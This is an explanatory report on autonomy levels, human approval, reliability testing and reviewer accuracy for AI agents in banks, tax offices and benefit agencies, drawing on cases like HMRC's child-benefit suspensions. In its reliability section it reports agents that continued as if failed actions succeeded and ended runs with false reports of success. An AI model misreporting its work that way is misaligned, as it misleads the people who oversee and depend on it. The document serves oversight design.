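# Autonomous and supervised AI agents in regulated institutions: error costs, accountability and when autonomy is justified

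## Autonomy levels, the cost of errors and institutional duties

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a database connection, a web browser or an email account to read or change things outside itself. Banks, law firms, courts, tax offices and benefit agencies are starting to give agents work that their staff used to do. These institutions must justify their actions to regulators and to the people they affect, so each must decide which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval first.

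A tax office that also pays a family benefit might run two agents. The filing agent reads incoming letters and receipts and sends each one to the team it thinks should handle it. The payments agent compares benefit records with travel records and stops payments to parents who appear to have moved abroad. Both might make mistakes in 2% of cases. A colleague who receives a misfiled letter can forward it in a few minutes, with perhaps a day's delay. A wrongly stopped payment leaves a family short of money that week, and the family then has to prove that it was entitled to the benefit. The office can accept a 2% error rate in filing but not in stopping payments. An institution's *error tolerance* is the rate and kind of error it can accept in a process, given who bears the harm and whether anyone can repair it.

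Both jobs have real counterparts. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes an agent in a public-sector organisation that classifies and summarises incoming PDFs, emails and receipts, then emails them to the responsible unit. The payments agent resembles a check that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, ran in 2025 without an AI agent. The Home Office matched flight records against Child Benefit claims, and HMRC staff suspended payments by hand. HMRC suspended 23,794 claims in the first rollout, and by April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending.

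The 59% probably overstates the errors. HMRC suspended payments at the start of an enquiry, before reaching a finding, and later made it easier to pass by letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. But the money stopped on the day the enquiry opened. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit* reports that the data placed a mother on a flight when she was in hospital with sepsis and had never checked in.

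### Who acts: five levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels, each named after the human's remaining role. The examples below are from Safin and Balta and concern public offices.

| Level | Human's role | How the work divides | Example |
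|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person directs everything; the agent does a sub-task on command | An official asks about a policy; the agent finds and summarises the rules |
| 2 | Collaborator | Person and agent plan and work together | The agent drafts a permit assessment; the official edits sections and assigns checks |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the person for direction | The agent outlines a regulatory review and asks which statutes to put first |
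| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work but stops before consequential actions | The agent prepares a case file and waits for sign-off before writing to the record |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides and acts; the person monitors | The agent runs compliance checks from end to end; a supervisor looks at flagged exceptions |

At each higher level of autonomy, the person loses a means of control. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any moment. A consultant may only be able to pause the agent and send it comments. An approver can accept or refuse what the agent proposes. In Feng and colleagues' strict version, an observer has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

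A *supervised agent* is one whose consequential actions take effect only after a person approves them, which covers levels 1 to 4. A *fully autonomous agent* (level 5) decides and acts without a person approving its actions, though someone may be monitoring it. The border between the two is not sharp, because a level 4 agent makes many choices without asking. In the example that Feng and colleagues use for all five levels, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 4 it picks its own datasets and turns to the user only for things like passwords and the report's format. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which actions count as consequential, and Feng and colleagues do not settle how an agent could reliably recognise them by itself.

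*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and traces scales of this kind to an older ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work. Here, "consultant" and "collaborator" always refer to roles of the human, although *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists a scale that uses them for roles of the AI.

Autonomy in this sense is a design choice. The same model with the same tools can run at any of the five levels, and even a very capable agent can run at level 1 if its developers make it ask before each step. An agent that can do very little can also be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues mention one that can only call a calculator but does thousands of sums in the background with nobody watching. Hardly anyone would worry about it, because it can affect so little.

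### What the agent can touch: five levels of reach

An agent's reach is what it can access and change. Safin and Balta call this "agency" and divide it into five levels as well, each normally including the powers of the levels below it.

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on text that someone supplies | It summarises a document that an official pastes in |
| 2 | Use safe internal tools, cut off from other systems | It checks a draft form for missing fields and conflicting dates |
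| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | It searches a case-law database and returns a memo with citations |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | It creates a pending note that a caseworker can amend |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final entries in a record | It submits a filing that only a formal cancellation or appeal can reverse |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in reversibility, meaning how easily and completely someone can undo the action. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. The HMRC case supports this, since a member of staff made every suspension and the suspensions were no easier to undo. HMRC could restore and backdate the money, but people had still gone weeks without it. Human approval lowers the chance of a wrong action but does not reduce the damage if one occurs.

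Grading an action requires considering who will receive the result. Safin and Balta put their filing agent's emails at level 4 because the colleague who receives a stray item will notice and redirect it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that should wait for human approval. Both positions are reasonable, because a receipt sent to the wrong team is easy to recover but a medical letter sent to the wrong claimant is not, even though the agent uses the same email tool for both.

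Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy and its reach as separate design choices. Safin and Balta accept that a designer can set them separately, but argue that a regulated institution cannot do so freely. The more autonomously an agent acts, the fewer chances people have to correct a mistake before it takes effect, so its reach must be limited to tasks it performs reliably. The law also narrows an agent's reach by reserving some decisions for people and restricting which data a system may use.

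Two different designs satisfy both constraints. An agent can continuously scan new legislation and post briefings on an internal page without approval, because it only reads and reports. Another can update official records and send formal notices, because an official triggers every step. An agent that files contracts into authoritative records without human approval has both high autonomy and high reach, and Safin and Balta consider it the hardest to deploy. Their trade-off curves are sketches, not based on measurements.

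They also expect the limits to change as models improve, so a task that needs an approver today may run without one under a stronger model. That seems right as far as error rates go, since a stronger model makes fewer wrongful stops, but each wrongful stop does as much harm as before.

### Approval points, escalation and staged writes

An institution can shift an agent along both scales without changing the model. An *approval point* is a fixed step at which the agent must stop until a person agrees, however confident or accurate the agent is. Because the stop is unconditional, an auditor can see in advance where the checks are. Adding an approval point moves that step of the work down to level 4, and removing it moves the step up to level 5.

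*Escalation* means that the agent handles routine cases alone and hands a case to a person when the case meets a set condition or the agent is unsure. This depends on the agent noticing that a case is unusual, so an agent that is confidently wrong does not escalate its errors. The filing system that Safin and Balta describe first required an expert to confirm the classification of every item before the email went out. As accuracy improved, the designers removed this approval point and kept an escalation rule that sends items below a confidence threshold to an expert.

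A *staged write* limits the agent's reach instead. The agent writes to a draft or pending record, and the change becomes official only when someone, or a later step, commits it. A level 5 action becomes a level 4 action while the draft is pending. HMRC did something similar when it restarted its check in March 2026. It now gives claimants a month to prove eligibility before it suspends payment, so the person who knows the facts best can contest the suspension before it takes effect. Designers can also build a tool to reject certain requests whatever the model attempts, which is a stronger limit than an instruction in the agent's prompt.

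The IMDA framework includes an example that combines these devices. Dayos, a business software company, graded its own IT support tickets by the severity of an error, reversibility, and whether human review was feasible at each step. An agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The account comes from the company itself and gives no error rates, so it illustrates the method without showing that it works.

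### When review pays

Review costs money, and a simple calculation shows when it is worth it. Let *p* be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, *C* the average cost of an error that goes through, and *r* the cost of reviewing one action. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. Without review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *C*. With review it is *r* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *C*, since the office pays for the check and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper when

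*p* × *d* × *C* > *r*.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent condition for software that reads fields from financial documents. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every field, because the fields differ in what an error costs and in how good the reviewers are.

In this illustration, both agents err in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. A filing error costs £20 to correct and a check costs £3. Review saves 0.02 × 0.7 × £20 = £0.28 per letter, far less than the £3 it costs. A wrongful stop costs £10,000, counting the family's hardship, the appeal and the staff time, and a check costs £25 because someone must examine the case properly. Review saves 0.02 × 0.7 × £10,000 = £140 per case, more than five times what it costs.

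These conclusions are robust. Even a perfect reviewer would save only £0.40 per letter, so training reviewers cannot make checking letters worthwhile at these prices. For stopped payments, review still pays if the reviewer catches only one error in seven, and the agent's error rate would have to fall below about 0.36%, or one case in 280, before the office could drop the check on cost grounds. However, review does not make the payments agent safe. Out of 10,000 stops, 200 are wrong and reviewers catch 140, so 60 families still lose their money. The office has to measure *p* and *d* on its own cases, and *d* is easier to overestimate. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (*automation bias*), and a reviewer who has approved 500 correct cases in a row may not read the next one carefully.

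Two refinements have opposite effects on how much review is worthwhile. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the delay each review causes for the work waiting behind it. In an office with a backlog, this raises the true review cost *r* above the reviewer's wages, so fewer actions are worth checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the spread of errors, because an unreviewed mistake can feed later actions that nobody reviews either. The cost per action in its model is *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*), where *a* is the share of actions without review, *c* the review cost, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* the strength of the spread. If *β* is zero, it is best to review either every action or none. If errors spread strongly enough, it is best to review some actions even when *h* is less than *c*. In the paper's illustration, where *h* is a third of *c*, the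 best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

For the filing agent, *h* is £0.40 and *c* is £3, so any checking is worth its cost only if *β* exceeds 3.25. In other words, a letter misfiled in a fully unreviewed process must do more than four times the harm of an isolated mistake. That could happen if a payments agent downstream treated a missing letter as a failure to reply.

### What the calculation leaves out

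The result depends on whose losses are included in *C*. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, which averages about 23 pence across the roughly 14,000 claimants it confirmed as eligible. An office that counted only compensation as the cost of an error would conclude that checking benefit suspensions is a waste of money. In its advance assessment, HMRC foresaw harm to eligible claimants but described it as a small administrative burden.

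Even an honest estimate of *C* assumes that the office may trade a person's entitlement against savings, which is not true of some entitlements. Under the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal agencies sort automated decisions into four impact levels. Effects at levels I and II are mostly reversible and brief, and a system may decide without direct human involvement. Effects at level III can be hard to reverse and ongoing, and those at level IV are irreversible. At both of these levels a person must make the final decision, however low the system's error rate.

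The calculation also averages errors as if they were independent, but software tends to repeat the same error wherever the same circumstances recur. HMRC's data covered only flights, so a parent who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border appeared never to have returned. The first rollout included around 800 residents of Northern Ireland. Unlike a clerk's mistake on one file, which harms one family, a flaw in a matching rule affects every family that fits the pattern before the first complaint arrives.

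Removing a check can have the same effect. In the pilot, experienced staff looked for signs of current employment in British payroll records before they suspended anyone's payments. HMRC dropped that step from the rollout because it had only temporary staff, who could not do it reliably. After bringing back a simpler version in October, it restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

Trials can also miss rare, very large losses. Suppose, again for illustration, that each action carries a one-in-a-million chance of a £50 million loss. That adds £50 to the expected cost of every action, twice the price of a review. A trial of 10,000 cases would almost certainly contain no such loss, so the office would set *C* far too low. Average cost is also a poor guide to losses that would close the institution, because it would not survive to recover them in later years.

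### The duties that come with regulation

A regulated institution must meet certain duties even when they don't save it money, and those duties cover its software as well as its staff. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small dispute over an air fare decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt booked, flew and applied within the 90 days, but did not get a refund.

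Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken the reasonable care it owed its customer, who had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The customer had no duty to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

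The Air Canada decision is not strong authority. As Business Law Today points out, it did not come from a court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving no reason for its view of the chatbot and leaving out the contract terms it relied on. Still, the reasoning is hard to escape, and it applies beyond refunds. As far as the decision shows, the chatbot could only answer questions, and an answer to a customer was enough to make the airline liable. Low reach therefore protects an institution less than the scale suggests when its agent talks to the public.

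A named person inside the institution has to be accountable for the system. The Canadian directive makes the senior official in charge of the programme responsible for assessing and testing the system and providing recourse. HMRC had not appointed such a person for its travel-data check. Staff at a workshop in May 2025 decided to remove the payroll check, and an internal audit later found that nobody had formally assessed the risk.

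That person must be able to give reasons. The directive entitles people refused a benefit by a higher-impact system to a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. Language models can write fluent explanations on request, but these are poor evidence of what produced the decision. Reasons therefore need to be backed by an *audit trail*, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct what was done, on what information and under whose authority. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and recording on whose behalf it acts. Audits quickly reveal gaps in such records. HMRC, for example, could not tell the auditors how many claimants had received its longer form, or how long it took on average to restore a payment.

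Records also help institutions show that they treat people equally. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the British financial regulator that uses the same five autonomy levels, warns that models may answer similar questions differently, while a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another. Canada requires agencies to test for unintended bias before launch. These duties remain when a person signs off on the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision.

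People affected by a decision need a way to appeal, and how well it serves them depends on what it demands of them. HMRC's claimants could ask for a reconsideration and then appeal. Before that, for travel to most European countries, they had a month to answer a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, with their payments already suspended. HMRC terminated payments to people who did not respond, so an eligible parent who missed the letter could be counted as a confirmed case of fraud or error.

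## How reliably AI agents do institutional work

The 2% error rate of the tax office's two agents was an assumption. A real office has to measure its own, and published test scores are a poor substitute. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of agents typically report one accuracy figure from a single run. An agent that scores 90% might handle nine kinds of case perfectly and always fail on the tenth, in which case the office could keep the tenth kind for its staff. Or it might get every kind of case wrong one time in ten, and then any case could contain an error.

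Repeating each task separates the two agents. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, introduced a measure called pass^k for this purpose. It is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Over 20 attempts, the agent with one blind spot keeps its 90%, while the agent with scattered errors falls to about 12%. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimates are

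pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With four successes in five attempts, pass@3 is 100% and pass^3 is 40%.

Pass@k suits programming because programmers can let an agent try ten times and keep the version that passes their tests. Offices rarely have a test that identifies the correct decision, and an agent's attempts there may have consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formulas for repeated attempts are valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Payments don't meet this condition, because a second attempt sends the money again.

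### Why long tasks go wrong

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, any error makes it fail, and errors are independent across steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time then completes the task with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 95% of the time. To fail in only one case in 1,000, it could make an error only about once in 50,000 steps.

Real agents can do better or worse than this. An agent that gets an error message from a database can correct its query and carry on, so a wrong step need not spoil the task. But in experiments described in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), earlier mistakes raised the error rate of later steps in models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. The model Qwen3 stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn when it was allowed to reason first. A model asked to reconsider may also replace a right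 answer with a wrong one.

Errors also cluster in particular tasks. This is the larger departure, and it shows only when someone repeats the same tasks many times.

### Repeated trials on office work

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 tasks from five lines of business: retail, travel booking, car insurance, IT support inside an online bank, and IT and HR support in a consulting firm. A simulated customer or employee makes a request and gives further facts only when asked. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change records. A program then checks the records and fails the attempt if any required change is missing or wrong, or if the agent changed anything it shouldn't have. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

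| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

*SEATauBench* (2026) uses the ratio in the last column as a measure of consistency. If Claude Opus 5 had faced an independent 66.5% chance of success on every attempt, it would have completed almost no task 20 times in a row (0.665^20 is about 0.03%). Instead, it did so on nearly half of the tasks and succeeded on about 36% of attempts at the rest. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so it got most tasks right on some attempts and wrong on others.

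Clustered errors are better for an institution than scattered ones, because it can find the cases an agent gets right every time, give it only those, and send the rest to staff. This works only if the institution can recognise a reliable case before the agent starts on it. Identifying such cases also takes more than 20 attempts, since an agent that errs on 5% of attempts still has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

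Scores like these go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 32% of the same tasks on one attempt. It completed 8% of the car insurance tasks, while Claude Opus 5 completed 66%. But newer models do not always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 63% of the car insurance tasks, and the later GPT-6 Astra completed 47%.

The failures are also hard to see from outside. Li and colleagues sorted them by what visibly went wrong, and on average 80% were problems with tools. In these cases, the agent did not recover when a tool returned an error, a lookup found nothing or a required earlier step was missing, and sometimes it continued as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed the records incorrectly, and some of these runs ended with a report of success. An agent's report of success is therefore weak evidence that the work is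 right.

### Has reliability improved?

When τ-bench appeared in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Those scores are now out of date, and a later review found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. Its successors are τ²-bench, in which the simulated user can also act on the shared system, and τ³-bench, which adds banking and spoken conversation.

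Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using the 26 airline tasks that contain no errors and GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. Their twelve measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and severity of harm. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible gains on GAIA.

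Newer models can still make fewer errors than older ones, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails or always succeeds scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model can therefore become much more accurate while its consistency score barely changes. An institution needs both figures, because accuracy determines how many cases go wrong and consistency determines whether it can predict which ones.

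Many models still gave different results when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, which matters to any office that takes requests from the public. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better at separating the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, and some recent models did worse. Escalation rules based on an agent's confidence depend on that separation. On the airline tasks, the most common rule breach was a wrong charge or refund. Severe breaches were rare in the latest models.

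Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made a fifth of tool operations fail and found that most models coped well, whereas tool problems were the main kind of failure that Li and colleagues recorded. The results probably differ because retrying fixes a timeout but not a refusal that the agent caused by skipping a step. Both studies use simulated customers and invented records. Rabanser and colleagues also drew their airline results from only 26 tasks and had a language model judge rule breaches, so small differences between models mean little.

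### Finance and legal tasks

The office tasks above are mostly short. Li and colleagues' tasks need four to nine actions on average. Work in banks and law firms often takes longer. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks, split evenly between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Practitioners wrote the tasks, and experienced professionals estimate that each takes one to two hours. The agents get the same files and software a person would use. The headline scores come from single attempts, so they show what agents can do for a banker who checks the result, but not how often an unchecked agent would fail.

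Many newer tests exist, including BankerToolBench for investment banking and a legal agent benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, both listed in the survey *Work Agents* (2026). But this kind of work often has no single right answer. Two competent analysts will value the same company differently, so *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) grades agents' financial models against observed professional practice. To measure an error rate for such work, an institution first has to decide what counts as an error.

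Results from repeated trials are less encouraging for longer analysis than for customer service. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) had agents attempt each multi-stage analytical task three times, and counted a task as passed only if every decision in all three attempts was right. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 31% of the 48 tasks labelled "go" and got 54% right at least once. It got none of the 18 tasks labelled "divert" right on any attempt. In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents passed none, and the best agent passed 11%.

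### Task length and the 50% threshold

The best-known figures on agents come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent an even chance of success. A long horizon therefore means that the agent can do difficult work, not that it can work alone for that long.

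These horizons have grown very fast. METR put GPT-5, from August 2025, at about two and a quarter hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR now warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

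A 50% threshold says little to a benefit office that can accept one error in 1,000. The horizon shrinks as the standard rises, and a rough calculation shows how fast. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated that the best models of early 2026 could do tasks of about two hours with 50% success and about 40 minutes with 80% success. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which is the shape that METR fits, the length at which an agent succeeds with probability *q* is

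*t*(*q*) = 2 hours × ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^0.79,

where the two estimates fix the exponent. For 99% success this gives about three minutes, and for 99.9% about 30 seconds.

The 30-second estimate is too speculative to plan around, because it extrapolates far beyond the data. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, since estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Its set has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Even the 80% figure depends on the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for uncertain task times might raise it by about a fifth. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to the others, so the length of task that an agent can do almost without error should keep rising.

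An average success rate for tasks of one length also hides differences between those tasks. Li and colleagues found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

The figures are lower still for real work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes in Google's internal data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after adjusting for vague or impossible assignments.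 METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is four hours. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and they take longer than colleagues who know it.

### Showing that an agent is good enough

None of these scores measures how often an agent will go wrong on an office's own files, so the office has to test the agent on those files. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all come out right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. An office that finds no errors in *n* cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

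Under this rule, if one error turns up, the office needs about 4,750 cases in all to support the same claim. An agent that errs once in 3,000 cases on average has a third of the error rate the standard allows, yet it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases. Looser standards take far fewer cases to test. Reviewing the tax office's payments agent would no longer be worth the cost if its error rate fell below about 0.36%, and a little over 800 cases without an error would show that.

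The cases must all be different. Running an agent 20 times on each of 150 files gives 3,000 results but tests it on only 150 files, so an agent that fails on a kind of file missing from the 150 will pass. Li and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error by treating the 20 attempts at a task as one cluster. Someone also has to establish the right answer in each case. If checkers notice only 70% of the errors, 3,000 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 0.14%. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the office needs about 4,300.

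An office can gather these cases while the agent is still supervised. The agent proposes a decision, a staff member decides independently, and the office compares the two. Utah has put an AI system for prescription renewals through a supervised period of this kind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the versions of the model, prompts, tools and checks with every result. It also warns that a tally of completed checks doesn't show whether the checks were sound.

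Those records matter because a result holds only for the system that the office tested. A supplier's update can make an agent worse at one job while improving it at most others. On Li and colleagues' car insurance tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 16 percentage points lower than GPT-5.4's. Contracts should therefore let the institution keep the version it tested until it has repeated the test on the new one. The office can also change the system without noticing, for instance by rewording an instruction or renaming a database field.

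Even when the software stays the same, a new benefit rule, a redesigned form or a rise in fraud brings cases that the test did not contain. Regular sampling after launch helps, but small samples detect only large changes. If a fortnightly sample of 100 cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

Test cases can also be unrepresentative from the start. The gap in HMRC's flight data at the Irish land border affected residents of Northern Ireland, who held only about one in 30 of the Child Benefit claims that HMRC suspended. A random sample of 3,000 suspended claims would contain about 100 from Northern Ireland, probably enough to expose the flaw. A sample from England alone would contain none and could show no errors. Even if all 100 Northern Ireland cases in the random sample were correct, they would show only that the error rate for that group was below 3%.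 If an institution owes equal treatment to small groups, it has to draw extra cases from each of them.

### Compared with what?

The alternative to an agent is usually a member of staff, who also makes mistakes, but few tests of agents measure how many. METR bases the length of a task on the people who completed it successfully, so the figure excludes other people's failed attempts. Li and colleagues' ranking includes no human staff. HMRC's manual suspensions don't show how often staff make mistakes either, because poor data and the missing payroll check caused many of the wrong ones.

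An institution can measure its staff's error rate by giving them the same cases as the agent, without telling them which ones are part of the test, and having a more senior colleague settle the disagreements. The result may favour the agent. If staff get 2% of cases wrong, about 150 cases without an error from the agent are enough to show that it does better, and an office that insisted on an error rate of one in 1,000 would keep the worse process in the meantime. The comparison also has to cover who the errors affect. An agent that is wrong in 1% of cases may be worse than staff who are wrong in 2% if its errors all fall on the same few hundred families.

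## How well human reviewers catch an agent's errors

Reviewing the tax office's payments agent looked worthwhile on the assumption that reviewers catch 70% of wrongful stops. The 2% error rate was also an assumption. If real reviewers catch far fewer than 70%, human approval protects fewer families than the office believes.

### People and AI deciding together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did a task separately and together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In more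 than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an approver does.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, an AI system spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers with 69%. With the same set-up for classifying photographs of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

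A weak reviewer can therefore do harm by overturning correct decisions, which the earlier calculation of when review pays left out. Let *f* be the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects and *K* the cost of each such rejection. Review is then cheaper than no review when

*p* × *d* × *C* > *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If the tax office's reviewers performed the same way on 10,000 proposed stops, they would spare 88 of the 200 wrongly selected families but cancel 980 justified stops. Review would save £880,000 by preventing wrongful stops and cost £250,000 in staff time, so it would still save money overall unless each wrongly cancelled stop cost the office more than about £640.

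The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate today's agents, and their results varied widely. However, showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference to how well the human and AI performed together, a finding that bears directly on supervised agents.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People miss errors even when no machine is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 scientific peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training helped only a little.

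Automation bias also makes human review less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A benefits officer who approves a wrongful stop proposed by an agent makes an error of commission. Requiring the officer's approval does not prevent errors of omission, because an officer who sees only the stops that the agent proposes never sees the fraudulent claims it missed.

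*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

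An agent's work is harder to check than a single prediction because it involves many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

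The next study asked people to judge finished tasks. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the display showed the agent's steps as a flowchart, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the final study, an improved interface helped people find errors faster but barely changed their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident in the agent than before. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, and the middle study used a model from 2024. The finding about process still matters to institutions that rely on audit trails, because a tidy list of steps can reassure a reviewer without showing that the result is right.

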